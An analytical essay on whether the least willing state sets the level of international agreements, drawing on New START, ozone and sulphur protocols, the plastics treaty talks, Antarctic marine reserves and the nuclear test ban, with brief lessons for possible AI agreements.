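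The United States was the laggard on the existing limits, because Russia offered to keep them and Washington did not accept. But the Americans said they wanted a broader treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, complained that New START left out tactical (mostly short-range) nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more. He also wanted to address the growth of China's arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends letting the treaty lapse, arguing that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023, so keeping it would have bound only the United States.

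Schneider has a point about verification. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. His argument is weaker on the warhead numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, State Department reports after the suspension found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Russia apparently cared more about keeping the limits, while the United States cared more about verifying them and covering more weapons.

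Including China would have lowered the ceiling further. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said the day after the treaty expired that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage". China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If Washington treats China as a pivotal party, Underdal's law allows no agreement until China changes its mind. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China, but after the treaty expired his officials proposed multilateral talks. In November 2026, the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters'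 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

An expiry date can help states reach an agreement, because a government that expects to lose its veto after signing has a reason to commit to less, or not to sign at all. Suppose the keener state's stake is 3 and the laggard does not yet know whether its own will be 2.5 or 1.5, which are equally likely. If the laggard must commit permanently before it finds out, the best common level gives it an average payoff of 8. Acting alone gives it about 8.1, so it refuses every permanent rule. If it can leave once it knows its stake, a common level of 5 gives it an average payoff of about 9.1, and it signs. An end date works in a similar way, although the laggard has to wait for it. The keener state risks losing the agreement later, but without the end date there might have been no agreement.

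### Why the laggard keeps its veto under a matching pledge

If the parties to a matching pledge cannot agree, each state always acts alone. Neither has accepted a fixed level, so the more ambitious state has no existing rule it could defend by refusing to change it.

With stakes of 3 and 2.5, as before, both states start at the laggard's favourite level of 5. If the laggard's stake later falls to 2.2, perhaps because its government now thinks the danger is smaller, its favourite common level falls to 4.4. Under a matching pledge, it cuts its restraint to 4.4 and its rival follows. Under a treaty that continues until both agree to change it, the keener state vetoes the cut and both stay at 5.

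The treaty would hold in this case even if the laggard could withdraw freely. At a common level of 5, the laggard's payoff is 9.5, compared with about 9 if it left and both states acted alone. Leaving becomes worthwhile only if its stake falls below about 2.1. Unlike a matching pledge, a treaty with easy withdrawal therefore gives the keener state some protection if the laggard's stake falls. Costly withdrawal gives it more, so the exit conditions in proposed AI agreements matter as well as the limits.

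The common level under a matching pledge can also rise without a vote. If the laggard's stake rises from 2.5 to 2.8, the common level rises to 5.6. If instead the keener state's stake falls from 3 to 2 while its rival's stays at 2.5, the two states swap places and the common level drops to 4.

Since New START lapsed, Russia's policy has been a one-sided matching pledge. Its foreign ministry first said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's terms. About a week later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits, but "only while the United States does not exceed the outlined limits", as The Moscow Times reported in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if U.S. Does* (2026). He also said he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. The United States has made no such promise. Russia cannot veto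 a US increase above 1,550 deployed warheads, but its own pledge would then end.

Exceeding the limits would still have a drawback for Washington, because Russia would also be free to expand. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could as much as double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate that Russia could get ahead in such a race.

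Each government also needs to know what the other is doing. Under the treaty, the two sides inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Now they have to rely on intelligence assessments, which *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (Höller, 2026) calls "a fragile foundation for nuclear stability". These assessments can be quite good, since they led the United States to suspect that Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. But the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks Russia could act about as quickly.

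## Tests on environmental treaties

New START is an example of a reluctant party holding an agreement back, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens. Environmental treaties offer more evidence because there are many of them and researchers can compare countries' promises with their emissions.

Underdal's law is hard to test because governments sign only treaties they find acceptable, so every signed treaty seems to confirm that the parties stayed within the laggard's limit. Read that way, the law is true by definition. A proper test needs evidence of the limit from outside the treaty, such as what each government said before the talks that it would accept. It also needs an estimate of what countries would have done without a treaty, because a country gives up nothing by promising what it was going to do anyway.

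The statistical studies of the two most closely examined treaties, on ozone and on sulphur, estimate only what countries would have done without them. They can show that a treaty added little, but not that it was set at the most the laggard would accept. In the two-state model with stakes of 3 and 2.5, the laggard would accept a treaty at up to 6.9 each, which would raise total restraint from 5.5 to 13.8. A treaty at 3.5 each would add little, yet it would ask for only about half of what the laggard would accept. When a treaty adds little, the reason may be the laggard's unwillingness to accept more, but the parties may also have agreed to less because they did not trust one another to comply.

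### How often everyone has to agree

Hovi and Sprinz report that 47% of written decision rules and 79% of rules in practice require every government's consent. These figures come from the International Regimes Database. The full table covers every type of decision rule.

| Decision rule | Written rules | Rules used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No decision rule | 14% (233) | 3% (43) |
| Unanimity | 27% (443) | 21% (275) |
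| Consensus | 20% (330) | 58% (754) |
| Weighted or unweighted voting | 3% (47) | 0% (5) |
| Qualified majority | 22% (360) | 8% (104) |
| Simple majority | 3% (55) | 1% (15) |
| Right to opt out or object | 10% (166) | 7% (95) |

The numbers in brackets count rules, not treaties, since one part of a regime can have several rules.

Consensus, which usually means that nobody objects, accounts for the whole increase from 47% to 79%. Unanimity becomes slightly less common, and qualified majority voting falls by almost two-thirds.

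The 79% figure probably overstates how often a reluctant state had a real veto. Some treaties let governments vote when consensus fails. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, then allows three-quarters of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment. A state that expects to lose such a vote may let a measure pass by consensus in return for small changes. This counts as consensus in the database, even though the state could not have blocked the measure.

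On these figures, Underdal's condition holds for between half and four-fifths of environmental decisions. The table does not show whether the least willing government then got its way.

### CFC cuts and the Montreal Protocol

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, asked whether countries cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than they would have alone. They treated the ozone layer as a pure public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whether or not that country has helped to protect it. In theory, countries that contribute to such a good without cooperating give according to their income and how much they value the good.

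The cuts seemed to fit this theory. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation, and the same variables were related to which countries took part in the protocol's first stage. The treaty, they suggested, might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) again found the cuts consistent with Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. This corresponds to the level each state chooses alone in the two-state model.

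The legal scholar Cass Sunstein judged that acting alone on ozone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested whether countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on one another, and rejected free-riding as an explanation.

Even if the data are sound, the income result could look much the same whether countries acted alone or cooperated and shared the burden by ability to pay, because richer countries would cut more in both cases.

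The data may not be sound either. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that the emission figures behind the 1997 study were largely imputed, or estimated to fill gaps. These figures showed bigger cuts than countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme, and the imputation seemed to have created a link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, he rejected the positive, linear relationship that the argument depended on.

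Murdoch and Sandler (2009) defended the figures, which came from the World Resources Institute, in their reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*. They argued that governments in the 1980s could respond only to the information they had at the time, and that this was the data set available. That is a fair point about what governments believed about one another's emissions. But each government presumably knew its own emissions better than an outside institute did, and the study was meant to explain the cuts that governments actually made. Wagner's criticism seriously weakens the evidence that the protocol was symbolic, though it does not show that the protocol worked.

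Countries may also have changed their behaviour before the talks to get a better deal. Stranlund et al. (2002) examined whether countries had raised CFC production beforehand so that later cuts would start from a higher baseline. Because data were limited, they treated the United States and the rest of the world as two players. They found evidence that the two sides behaved differently and that world production rose as a result. If so, some of the later cuts only reversed this build-up, and the trend just before the talks is a poor guide to what would have happened without the talks. A government that expected a percentage cut in its AI training would have the same reason to expand first.

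The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions under the protocol's terms with emissions without cooperation. They estimated that production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty, and concluded that it had a real effect. The two results are compatible, because a treaty's first targets can require little beyond what countries were already doing and still prevent a large increase decades later.

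None of these studies measured what any government was prepared to accept in the negotiations. If Murdoch and Sandler's data are reliable, their results support the claim that the treaty's first targets added little. They do not support the claim that the least ambitious government set those targets, because governments that all wanted to cut CFCs for their own reasons might have signed something much stricter.

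### The Helsinki sulphur protocol

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 is closer to the uniform commitment in the model. Every party promised to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993.

In the 1960s, scientists began to link sulphur from continental Europe to acid lakes in Scandinavia. Several governments doubted the link until studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed it, according to Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*. European and North American governments then signed a framework convention in 1979 with general principles but no targets, and the Helsinki protocol added the first binding cuts. This illustrates Underdal's claim that arguments can move a reluctant state.

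Britain, Spain, Ireland, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the United States remained reluctant and did not ratify the protocol, while the others kept their 30% target. By Underdal's later definition, the states that stayed out were not pivotal to the protocol's adoption, but their emissions still affected how much good it did because sulphur drifts across borders.

The protocol's effect is hard to estimate because membership was voluntary. Countries that joined cut their emissions a great deal, but countries whose emissions were already falling had the least to lose by joining. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to correct for this with data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They found significant reductions among the countries that ratified, but no discernible effect of the protocol itself.

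*Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) used a longer series, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. It compared the change in emissions from before to after the protocol in ratifying countries with the change elsewhere over the same years. In a simple comparison, the protocol seemed to reduce emissions by about 6% a year. When each country was allowed its own underlying growth rate, the estimate fell to 3.1% a year, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

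To test whether chance could produce an effect of this size, Aakvik and Tjøtta invented 1,000 placebo protocols, assigned countries to them at random and estimated the effect of each. The real protocol's effect stood out from the placebo effects under some methods of drawing the placebos but not others, and they judged the evidence inconclusive. In the version published in a journal (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2011), they allowed each country's emissions to follow its own curved path over time and found no significant effect.

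Isaksen thinks these curves hid the effect. If emissions start to fall faster after a treaty, a curve fitted to the whole period follows the fall, leaving little of it to attribute to the treaty. She instead used the synthetic control method, comparing each ratifying country with a mix of countries that had not ratified, weighted to resemble it before the treaty process began. Her data covered the whole world from 1970 to 2008, so she could include countries outside Europe that the protocol was less likely to influence. She left out Germany and the countries most affected by the Soviet collapse.

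| Study | Countries and years | Estimated effect of the Helsinki protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | 19 European countries, 1980–94 | No discernible effect |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | 3.1% a year, significant in some tests |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011 | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | No significant effect |
| Isaksen, counting from 1980 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | 23% lower after five years, 22% after ten |
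| Isaksen, counting from 1987 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | Small and not significant |

The positive estimates are similar in size but describe different periods. A reduction of 3.1% a year over the eight years from 1986 to 1993 comes to about 22%, the same as Isaksen's figure after ten years. But the whole gap in Isaksen's estimate appeared in the five years after 1980, and the protocol did not open for signature until July 1985.

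She interprets the early fall as anticipation. The 1979 convention had already made sulphur the priority, and if governments knew that 1980 would be the baseline, they could start counting their cuts at once. She also mentions the opposite explanation, that countries whose emissions were falling were more inclined to ratify. Her method matches countries on their history before 1980, so it cannot rule out other changes in the ratifying countries soon afterwards. Her emission figures are estimates calculated from reported activity and assumed emission rates, so they may share some of the problems that Wagner found in the CFC data.

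The protocol's text seems to have added little after 1985, while the diplomacy that began in 1979 may have added a lot. Isaksen (2020) stood by the larger effect in the published version of her paper. The estimated effect depends mostly on when one thinks cooperation began, and statistical tests cannot establish that date.

Results for other agreements are just as mixed. Isaksen reports that Finus and Tjøtta found the targets of the 1994 Oslo protocol, which replaced Helsinki, to be very close to what their simulation predicted without cooperation. She herself estimates reductions after five years of 11% for nitrogen oxides and 15% for volatile organic compounds, the vapours that help to form smog.

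In *A Tale of Two Collectives*, Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) modelled emission cuts in 25 European nations. Their model explained cuts in sulphur better than cuts in nitrogen oxides. They attributed the difference to the model's assumption that each nation acts as a single decision-maker, which is less accurate for nitrogen oxide emissions. Underdal's law makes the same assumption, so it may also fit poorly where private companies make many of the decisions, as in American AI development.

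Most of this research concerns whether the protocol changed emissions, but one finding is indirect evidence about the laggard's limit. According to Isaksen, a 2003 study by Murdoch and colleagues found that some countries cut emissions by more than the 30% target, which gave others an incentive to free-ride. A state that voluntarily does more than a common rule requires would probably have accepted a stricter one, so these larger cuts are what one would expect if less willing members had held the target down. However, the negotiators might also have chosen 30% because it was a round figure that everyone could understand.

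### Membership and depth

Britain and the United States stayed out of the Helsinki protocol, but they might have joined if it had asked for less. Three years later, governments tried something close to this with nitrogen oxides. The Sofia protocol of 1988 asked countries to return their emissions to the 1987 level by the end of 1994 and to apply emission standards to major new sources. The United States got an earlier reference year, 1978.

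Isaksen's main sample includes 23 countries that belong to the 1979 convention. Twelve of them ratified Helsinki. All twelve also ratified Sofia, as did six others, including Britain, Spain and the United States. Her estimates suggest that after five years the average member had reduced its emissions by 11% under Sofia, compared with 23% under Helsinki. After ten years the difference was smaller, with reductions of 18% under Sofia and 22% under Helsinki.

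This looks like a trade-off between membership and depth, in which a treaty gains members by requiring less of each. But the comparison is rough, because nitrogen oxides are harder to control than sulphur, and governments might have agreed to less whatever the membership. Some countries also joined very late, such as Greece, which ratified the Sofia Protocol in 1998, four years after its deadline.

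In the model, the trade-off depends on how reluctant the new member is. Suppose three states each have a stake of 3. They would all prefer a uniform level of 9 each, for a total of 27. If a fourth state with a stake of 2 joins and the lowest bid binds everyone, the level falls to 8 but the total rises to 32. If the newcomer's stake is 1, the level falls to 4 and the total to 16, so the three would do better without it. In both cases, the newcomer would rather stay out and free-ride if it expected the others to go ahead.

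The agreement loses depth because the same rule applies to every member. If the original three kept their level of 9 and the newcomer accepted its own level, its membership would not reduce anyone else's restraint.

The 1991 Geneva protocol on volatile organic compounds gave countries some choice over what they promised. Most promised to cut emissions by 30% by 1999, from a baseline year they could choose between 1984 and 1990. Countries with low emissions could promise only to hold them steady, as Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary did. Isaksen estimates that the protocol reduced its members' emissions by 15% after five years and 20% after ten, so these choices do not seem to have made it ineffective. But some countries still did not join, including the United States and Canada, which signed without ratifying.

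Victor sees the same trade-off in climate policy. He argues that countries with very different preferences could reach a universal agreement only by watering it down to suit the least ambitious, and he thinks this happened with the 1992 UN climate convention. He relies on Underdal's theory and case studies and calls his essay a "thinkpiece", so it is more an informed interpretation of the history than a test.

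Victor also describes a trade-off between ambition and legal force. Research on the European acid rain agreements showed that governments were wary of making binding commitments they were unsure they could meet. When commitments were not binding, governments offered "stretch" goals that often turned out to be important. Research on North Sea pollution found a similar pattern, and also found that regular high-level conferences and progress reviews could turn these goals into plans that governments carried out.

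If Victor is right, the strictest target a laggard will accept depends on whether the target is legally binding. It will accept a stricter one as a political promise, because the consequences of missing it would be milder. This makes the law harder to test, since researchers would need to know a government's limit for the kind of agreement under discussion. A government may also promise more in a non-binding text because it does not intend to keep the promise.

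### Two European cases

Two European Community decisions come closer to testing the laggard's limit, because in each case we know which governments were reluctant or how they held up the talks. Hovi and Sprinz, relying on work by the political scientist Christoph Knill, count both as evidence against the law.

The Large Combustion Plant Directive set limits on pollution from power stations and other large plants. Governments negotiated it in the 1980s under a rule requiring unanimous agreement, and Britain was the least ambitious. Some governments at first joined Britain in wanting weak rules, but others compensated them until Britain was alone. Britain could still have vetoed the directive, but it made concessions and agreed.

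This case contradicts a simple version of the law, in which the most reluctant state gets what it wants. Britain gave way after it was isolated, and the compensation went to its partners. The case is weaker evidence against Underdal's own version, which requires governments to judge a proposal "only on its own merits". Once isolated, Britain's government was no longer doing so, because a veto would have made it the only country blocking the directive.

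Britain stayed out of the Helsinki protocol on sulphur in the same decade, although the protocol, like the directive, dealt with emissions from burning fuel. One plausible explanation is that Britain could ignore Helsinki without stopping anyone else, whereas vetoing the directive would have blocked its partners in the Community, whose agreement it needed on many other matters. Hovi and Sprinz emphasise this institutional setting, in which the result depends on whether an isolated government is willing to keep resisting.

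Two states negotiating alone cannot isolate each other in this way. If China were the laggard in talks with the United States, it would have no partners at the table for the United States to win over, and the same would be true if the roles were reversed. Other countries could still make refusal embarrassing or expensive, but only from outside the talks.

The other case concerns catalytic converters, which reduce pollution from car exhausts. Talks under the unanimity rule stalled in the late 1980s over whether to regulate small cars. This time, the coalition of laggards was large enough to hold. When the Community switched to majority voting, governments were able to agree on an ambitious policy.

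Hovi and Sprinz write that the law was "caught off guard" by these cases, but the catalyst decision fits it quite well. While every government had a veto, the reluctant ones blocked the measure. Once a majority could decide, they could no longer block it. The case resembles an experiment because the voting rule changed while the issue stayed the same. But it is only one case, and Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also contributed to the outcome.

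## Consensus talks stopped by a few states

In the catalyst case, the reluctant governments lost their veto once the Community moved to majority voting. Reluctant states still have a veto in the talks on a global plastics treaty, in the commission that manages Antarctic marine life, and under the treaty that would ban nuclear tests. Governments argued their positions openly in all three cases, so these cases give better evidence about the laggard's limit than the emission studies do. Estimating that limit still takes some guesswork, because a public position may be a bargaining position.

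### The plastics treaty

In 2022, the UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution that would address the full life cycle of plastics. Most states took this to include limits on production. A smaller group of oil and petrochemical producers wanted a treaty about managing waste.

The negotiating committee had a possible way around a holdout. Under its draft rules, members had to make every effort to reach consensus, but if they failed, two-thirds of those present and voting could decide, according to UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024). At the Paris session in 2023, Saudi Arabia refused to continue until the committee put this rule in brackets, which mark text as not agreed. Iran, India, Brazil and China backed Saudi Arabia, and the dispute took up two of the session's five days, according to Dialogue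 Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* The committee then adopted a statement that members disagreed about the rule and would "recall this lack of agreement" if anyone invoked it. Nobody invoked the rule in later sessions.

David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Dialogue Earth that the mere possibility of a vote makes governments negotiate in good faith, because none of them wants to lose one. That would explain why the reluctant states fought so hard over procedure before anyone had drafted a treaty.

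The plastics treaty talks were supposed to end in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, but they failed there and resumed in Geneva in August 2025. With two days left, the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, circulated a compromise text that had nothing on production or scope, dropped the references to harmful chemicals, and included only voluntary measures on plastic products. India called it a "good enough" starting point and China supported the chair's plan for continuing, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Dozens of delegations objected, including the EU, Canada, Kenya and the small island states. Over 80 countries rejected the text, according to Down To Earth's *Global plastics treaty talks hit rock bottom on last day* (2025).

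Vayas circulated a revised version at 12:48 am on the last day. Norway found it more balanced, and the EU, which had hoped for more, said that "the perfect cannot be the enemy of the good". Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, refused to accept it even as a basis for further talks. Nigeria, which had objected to the first text, said the second crossed its red lines by including global caps on production. The session ended without a treaty.

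Underdal's law explains why the committee could not adopt the stronger text. It explains less well why the weaker text failed, since that text was presumably much closer to the most reluctant states' limit. The Arab Group complained about the weaker text too, so even that text may have exceeded their limit, but the objections of more than 80 other countries would have blocked it anyway. Under consensus, ambitious states also have a veto, and the law does not predict when they will use it. No treaty is possible if the weakest text they will sign is stronger than the strongest text the most reluctant state will sign.

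A weak treaty would not stop any country from doing more on its own, but delegates in Geneva gave two reasons for refusing one, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Some saw no point in a provision that merely noted countries' ability to take national measures, which they could take already. Others feared it would "entrench the status quo for decades to come". The second worry is close to Scharpf's joint-decision trap, because the same holdouts could later block any attempt to strengthen the treaty.

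Suppose a weak treaty is worth 2 to the ambitious states and would be permanent, while refusing it leaves some chance of a treaty worth 8. Ignoring the harm from delay, refusing is the better choice if that chance is above one in four. In *Plastics treaty talks stall again*, the campaign group Trash Hero called the refusal of a weak plastics treaty a victory. It was one only if a better treaty follows, and the odds of that seem unlikely to improve if the holdouts keep their veto.

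Procedure as well as clashing preferences caused problems in Geneva. The chair's texts set aside much of what the working groups had drafted, and Japan complained that the revised one did not adequately reflect a package that a small group had spent the previous day on. The laggards also differed by issue. Oil producers were the laggards on production, but developed countries were on finance, where they preferred voluntary contributions, private partnerships and existing funds. Developing countries wanted a new fund with regular payments from rich countries.

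The majority then held a vote, though only on who would run the talks. Vayas resigned in October 2025. When the committee met in February 2026 to replace him, Kuwait, Iran and Russia wanted more time to find a consensus candidate, as Millard (2026) reports in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks*. After hours of argument, members elected Julio Cordano of Chile by secret ballot, with 63% of the votes, according to OceanCare's *Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2026). One campaigner told Millard that the treaty had "escaped the consensus trap".

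That seems premature, because electing a chair commits nobody to anything. Anyone who wanted to adopt a treaty by vote would have to reopen the fight over the voting rule and then win a two-thirds majority. Even then, the vote could not make the big plastic producers join.

Cordano's draft has since moved towards the reluctant side. In early December 2026, he released a revised informal text whose scope clause excludes hydrocarbons, the raw material of most plastic, according to Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*. Critics said it "reads like a wishlist from the US and Saudis", according to SEJ's *New Plastics Treaty Doc 'Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis'* (2026). These critics are campaigners, and the 80 or so governments that refused the weak text in Geneva might respond differently. The United States had begun to back away from production cuts before Busan, and under President Trump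 it privately pressed other countries to reject them, Dialogue Earth reports. Heads of delegation are due to meet in January, and formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### Marine reserves in the Southern Ocean

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has 27 members (26 states and the EU) and decides by consensus. In 2009, it promised a network of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean. It adopted one near the South Orkney Islands that year and one in the Ross Sea in 2016, and has adopted none since.

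The Ross Sea reserve took years of concessions. The United States and New Zealand at one point proposed protecting about 2.3 million square kilometres. They cut the area, and in 2015 added a zone that allows research fishing for krill. China then supported the proposal, and Russia followed a year later. The final reserve covers 1.55 million square kilometres, of which about 1.1 million are closed to commercial fishing. A separate zone allows limited research fishing for toothfish.

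The reserve's sponsors also gave way on how long it would last. Earlier drafts proposed 50 years, but the reserve runs for 35 years from December 2017 and lapses unless the members agree by consensus to continue it. China or Russia alone could therefore end it in 2052 by withholding consent.

This fits Underdal's law fairly well. The sponsors got a reserve, but they had to keep weakening it until the last two holdouts would accept it. The main concessions were changes to the measure itself rather than side payments, so his condition that parties consider a measure only on its merits still holds.

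The commission's krill rules show that a measure with an end date can lapse if a few states refuse to renew it. Since 1991, members have limited the krill catch in the Atlantic sector to 620,000 tonnes a year. From 2009, a further measure spread this catch across the region so that fleets would not take it all from the same feeding grounds, but it needed periodic renewal. In 2024, China and Russia refused to renew it (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*), so the whole catch can now come from one place. In 2025, the fleets reached the limit so quickly that the fishery closed early for the first time, and it closed early again in 2026.

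The overall limit is still in force, although China has pushed to lift it and Norway sought a higher one in 2026 but failed to win consensus. Unlike the measure that the members lost, the overall limit did not have to be renewed. Both measures covered the same fishery, and the same members decided on them by the same rule.

The ambitious members also tried to trade. Before the 2024 meeting, many delegates thought they had agreed to adopt new krill limits together with a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, where the fishing is concentrated, but the deal collapsed at the meeting. The following year, a few members tried to settle krill fishing separately. Chile, Argentina, the EU and others used their own veto to keep the two issues linked. They refused to expand krill fishing without safeguards for wildlife, according to Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill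 Fishing* (2025), which relays an account from the conservation group WWF.

UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports that China and Russia again blocked the proposed Antarctic Peninsula reserve in October 2026. The reserve would protect 456,000 square kilometres. According to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*, many members agreed to keep working on it between meetings, and one campaign group thinks agreement is now much closer. Delegates were also optimistic before the 2024 meeting, which did not create the reserve.

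At the 2026 meeting, China proposed its own reserve, covering 127,000 square kilometres of the Cosmonauts Sea, off East Antarctica. The reserve would expire after 20 years unless every member agreed to renew, amend or replace it. Daily Maverick's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026) quotes anti-fishing advocates who say the reserve's krill closures cover waters where nobody catches krill. If they are right, China would give up nothing by closing them. A companion proposal would limit the size and duration of future reserves and allow fishing in them. The members discussed both proposals and adopted neither.

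China's proposals probably show the level of ambition that the least ambitious member prefers. The other members could have had a reserve on roughly those terms, but they did not accept it. Their refusal is understandable, as it was in Geneva, because the proposed rules would have weakened later reserves too.

Scientific evidence helped to persuade governments to cut sulphur emissions, but Russia has responded to the evidence for reserves by demanding more. It proposed new criteria for reserves in 2022, and in 2023 it insisted on suspending the talks until members met its demands. Most members called those demands unachievable barriers. China's fleet took 37% of the krill catch in 2025, so the obstacle to agreement may not be a lack of data on penguins.

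### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, which is as ambitious as a test ban can be. India had blocked it in the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where it passed by a vote.

But the negotiators had also included a condition that a vote could not get around. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear weapons or nuclear technology at the time. The negotiators wanted to ensure that no nuclear power would give up testing while a rival remained free to test. The condition also lets any one of the 44 block a treaty that 179 states have ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 ratifications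 are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

If each of the nine holdouts had an 80% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would do so is about 13%. In reality, their decisions depend on one another. Russia withdrew its ratification after 23 years as a party in order to match the American position, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time") explains. So the clause gives a state little reason to ratify before its rivals, and Russia could undo its ratification without bringing down a treaty in force.

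| State | The treaty | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 1996; the Senate voted down ratification in 1999 | Trump said in late 2025 that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with Russia and China |
| China | Signed in 1996, never ratified | Says it observes a moratorium and denies testing |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Says it will resume only if the United States does so first |

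Even so, states now rarely test nuclear weapons. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Most of the treaty's 179 parties have no nuclear weapons to test, so the restraint that needs explaining is that of the nuclear powers.

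Part of the explanation is that each state expects the others to test if it does. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so a general return to testing would probably teach Chinese weapon designers more than American ones. Detection also discourages testing, because a test large enough to develop a new weapon would be hard to hide. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that oversees the treaty, says its monitoring network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world. He has an interest in saying so, and doubts about verification were among the Senate's reasons for rejecting the treaty. Since 2019, the State Department has raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities at lower yields, which are harder to verify from outside.

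The powers also never had to negotiate a numerical limit, because "no tests" means the same thing for all of them, apart from the dispute over very small explosions.

Underdal's law correctly predicts that a comprehensive test ban will not bind states that do not want it, but this does not mean those states will test. The moratorium works like a matching pledge set at the level the least ambitious state prefers, and for three decades that level has been zero tests for all the major powers. The level could change without anyone breaking a treaty. Russia has already said that it would consider itself free to test if the United States did.

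Floyd wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, which would remove the problem of who goes first. Six of the 44 states, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, would still not have ratified.

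## Majority votes with a right to opt out

Under an opt-out procedure, a majority adopts a rule, each state has a fixed time to object, and the rule then binds every state that has not objected. About a tenth of the written decision rules in environmental treaties work this way. The procedure drops the unanimity requirement that Underdal's law depends on, but a reluctant state can still exempt itself. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, any one of 44 states can keep the treaty out of force for everybody.

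### From proposal to binding rule

The International Whaling Commission combines majority votes with a right to opt out in a fairly simple way. Its member governments, with one vote each, set catch limits, seasons and protected species in a schedule attached to their treaty, the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). Changing the schedule requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting. The commission then notifies every government, and each has 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change binds them all.

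If a government does object, the change binds nobody for another 90 days, during which other governments may also object. It then takes effect for everyone except the objectors, who stay exempt until they withdraw their objections.

The extra 90 days can discourage objections, even though they may look like an invitation to leave. Suppose the earlier model has four states, three with a stake of 3 and a laggard with a stake of 1. If a uniform commitment needs all four, the laggard refuses every level, so each state acts alone and total restraint is 10. If the three can outvote the laggard and let it opt out, they can bind themselves to 9 each. The laggard still does 1, so the total is 28, and the payoff of each of the three rises from 25.5 to 43.5.

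However, the keen states can opt out too. One that objected and went back to 3 would get 61.5 if the other two stayed at 9. But the other two would then do better by objecting as well, and all three would return to 25.5. A keen state that expects the others to follow therefore has good reason to stay in. Without the extra 90 days, it could object on the last day and leave the others bound.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which sets catch limits in international waters off Canada, adds a similar protection for measures already in force. Under its *Convention on Cooperation in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries* (2017), a party can leave a measure that has been in force for a year by giving a year's notice. Once it has left, any other party can leave immediately. This resembles a matching pledge because one state's exit allows the others to leave.

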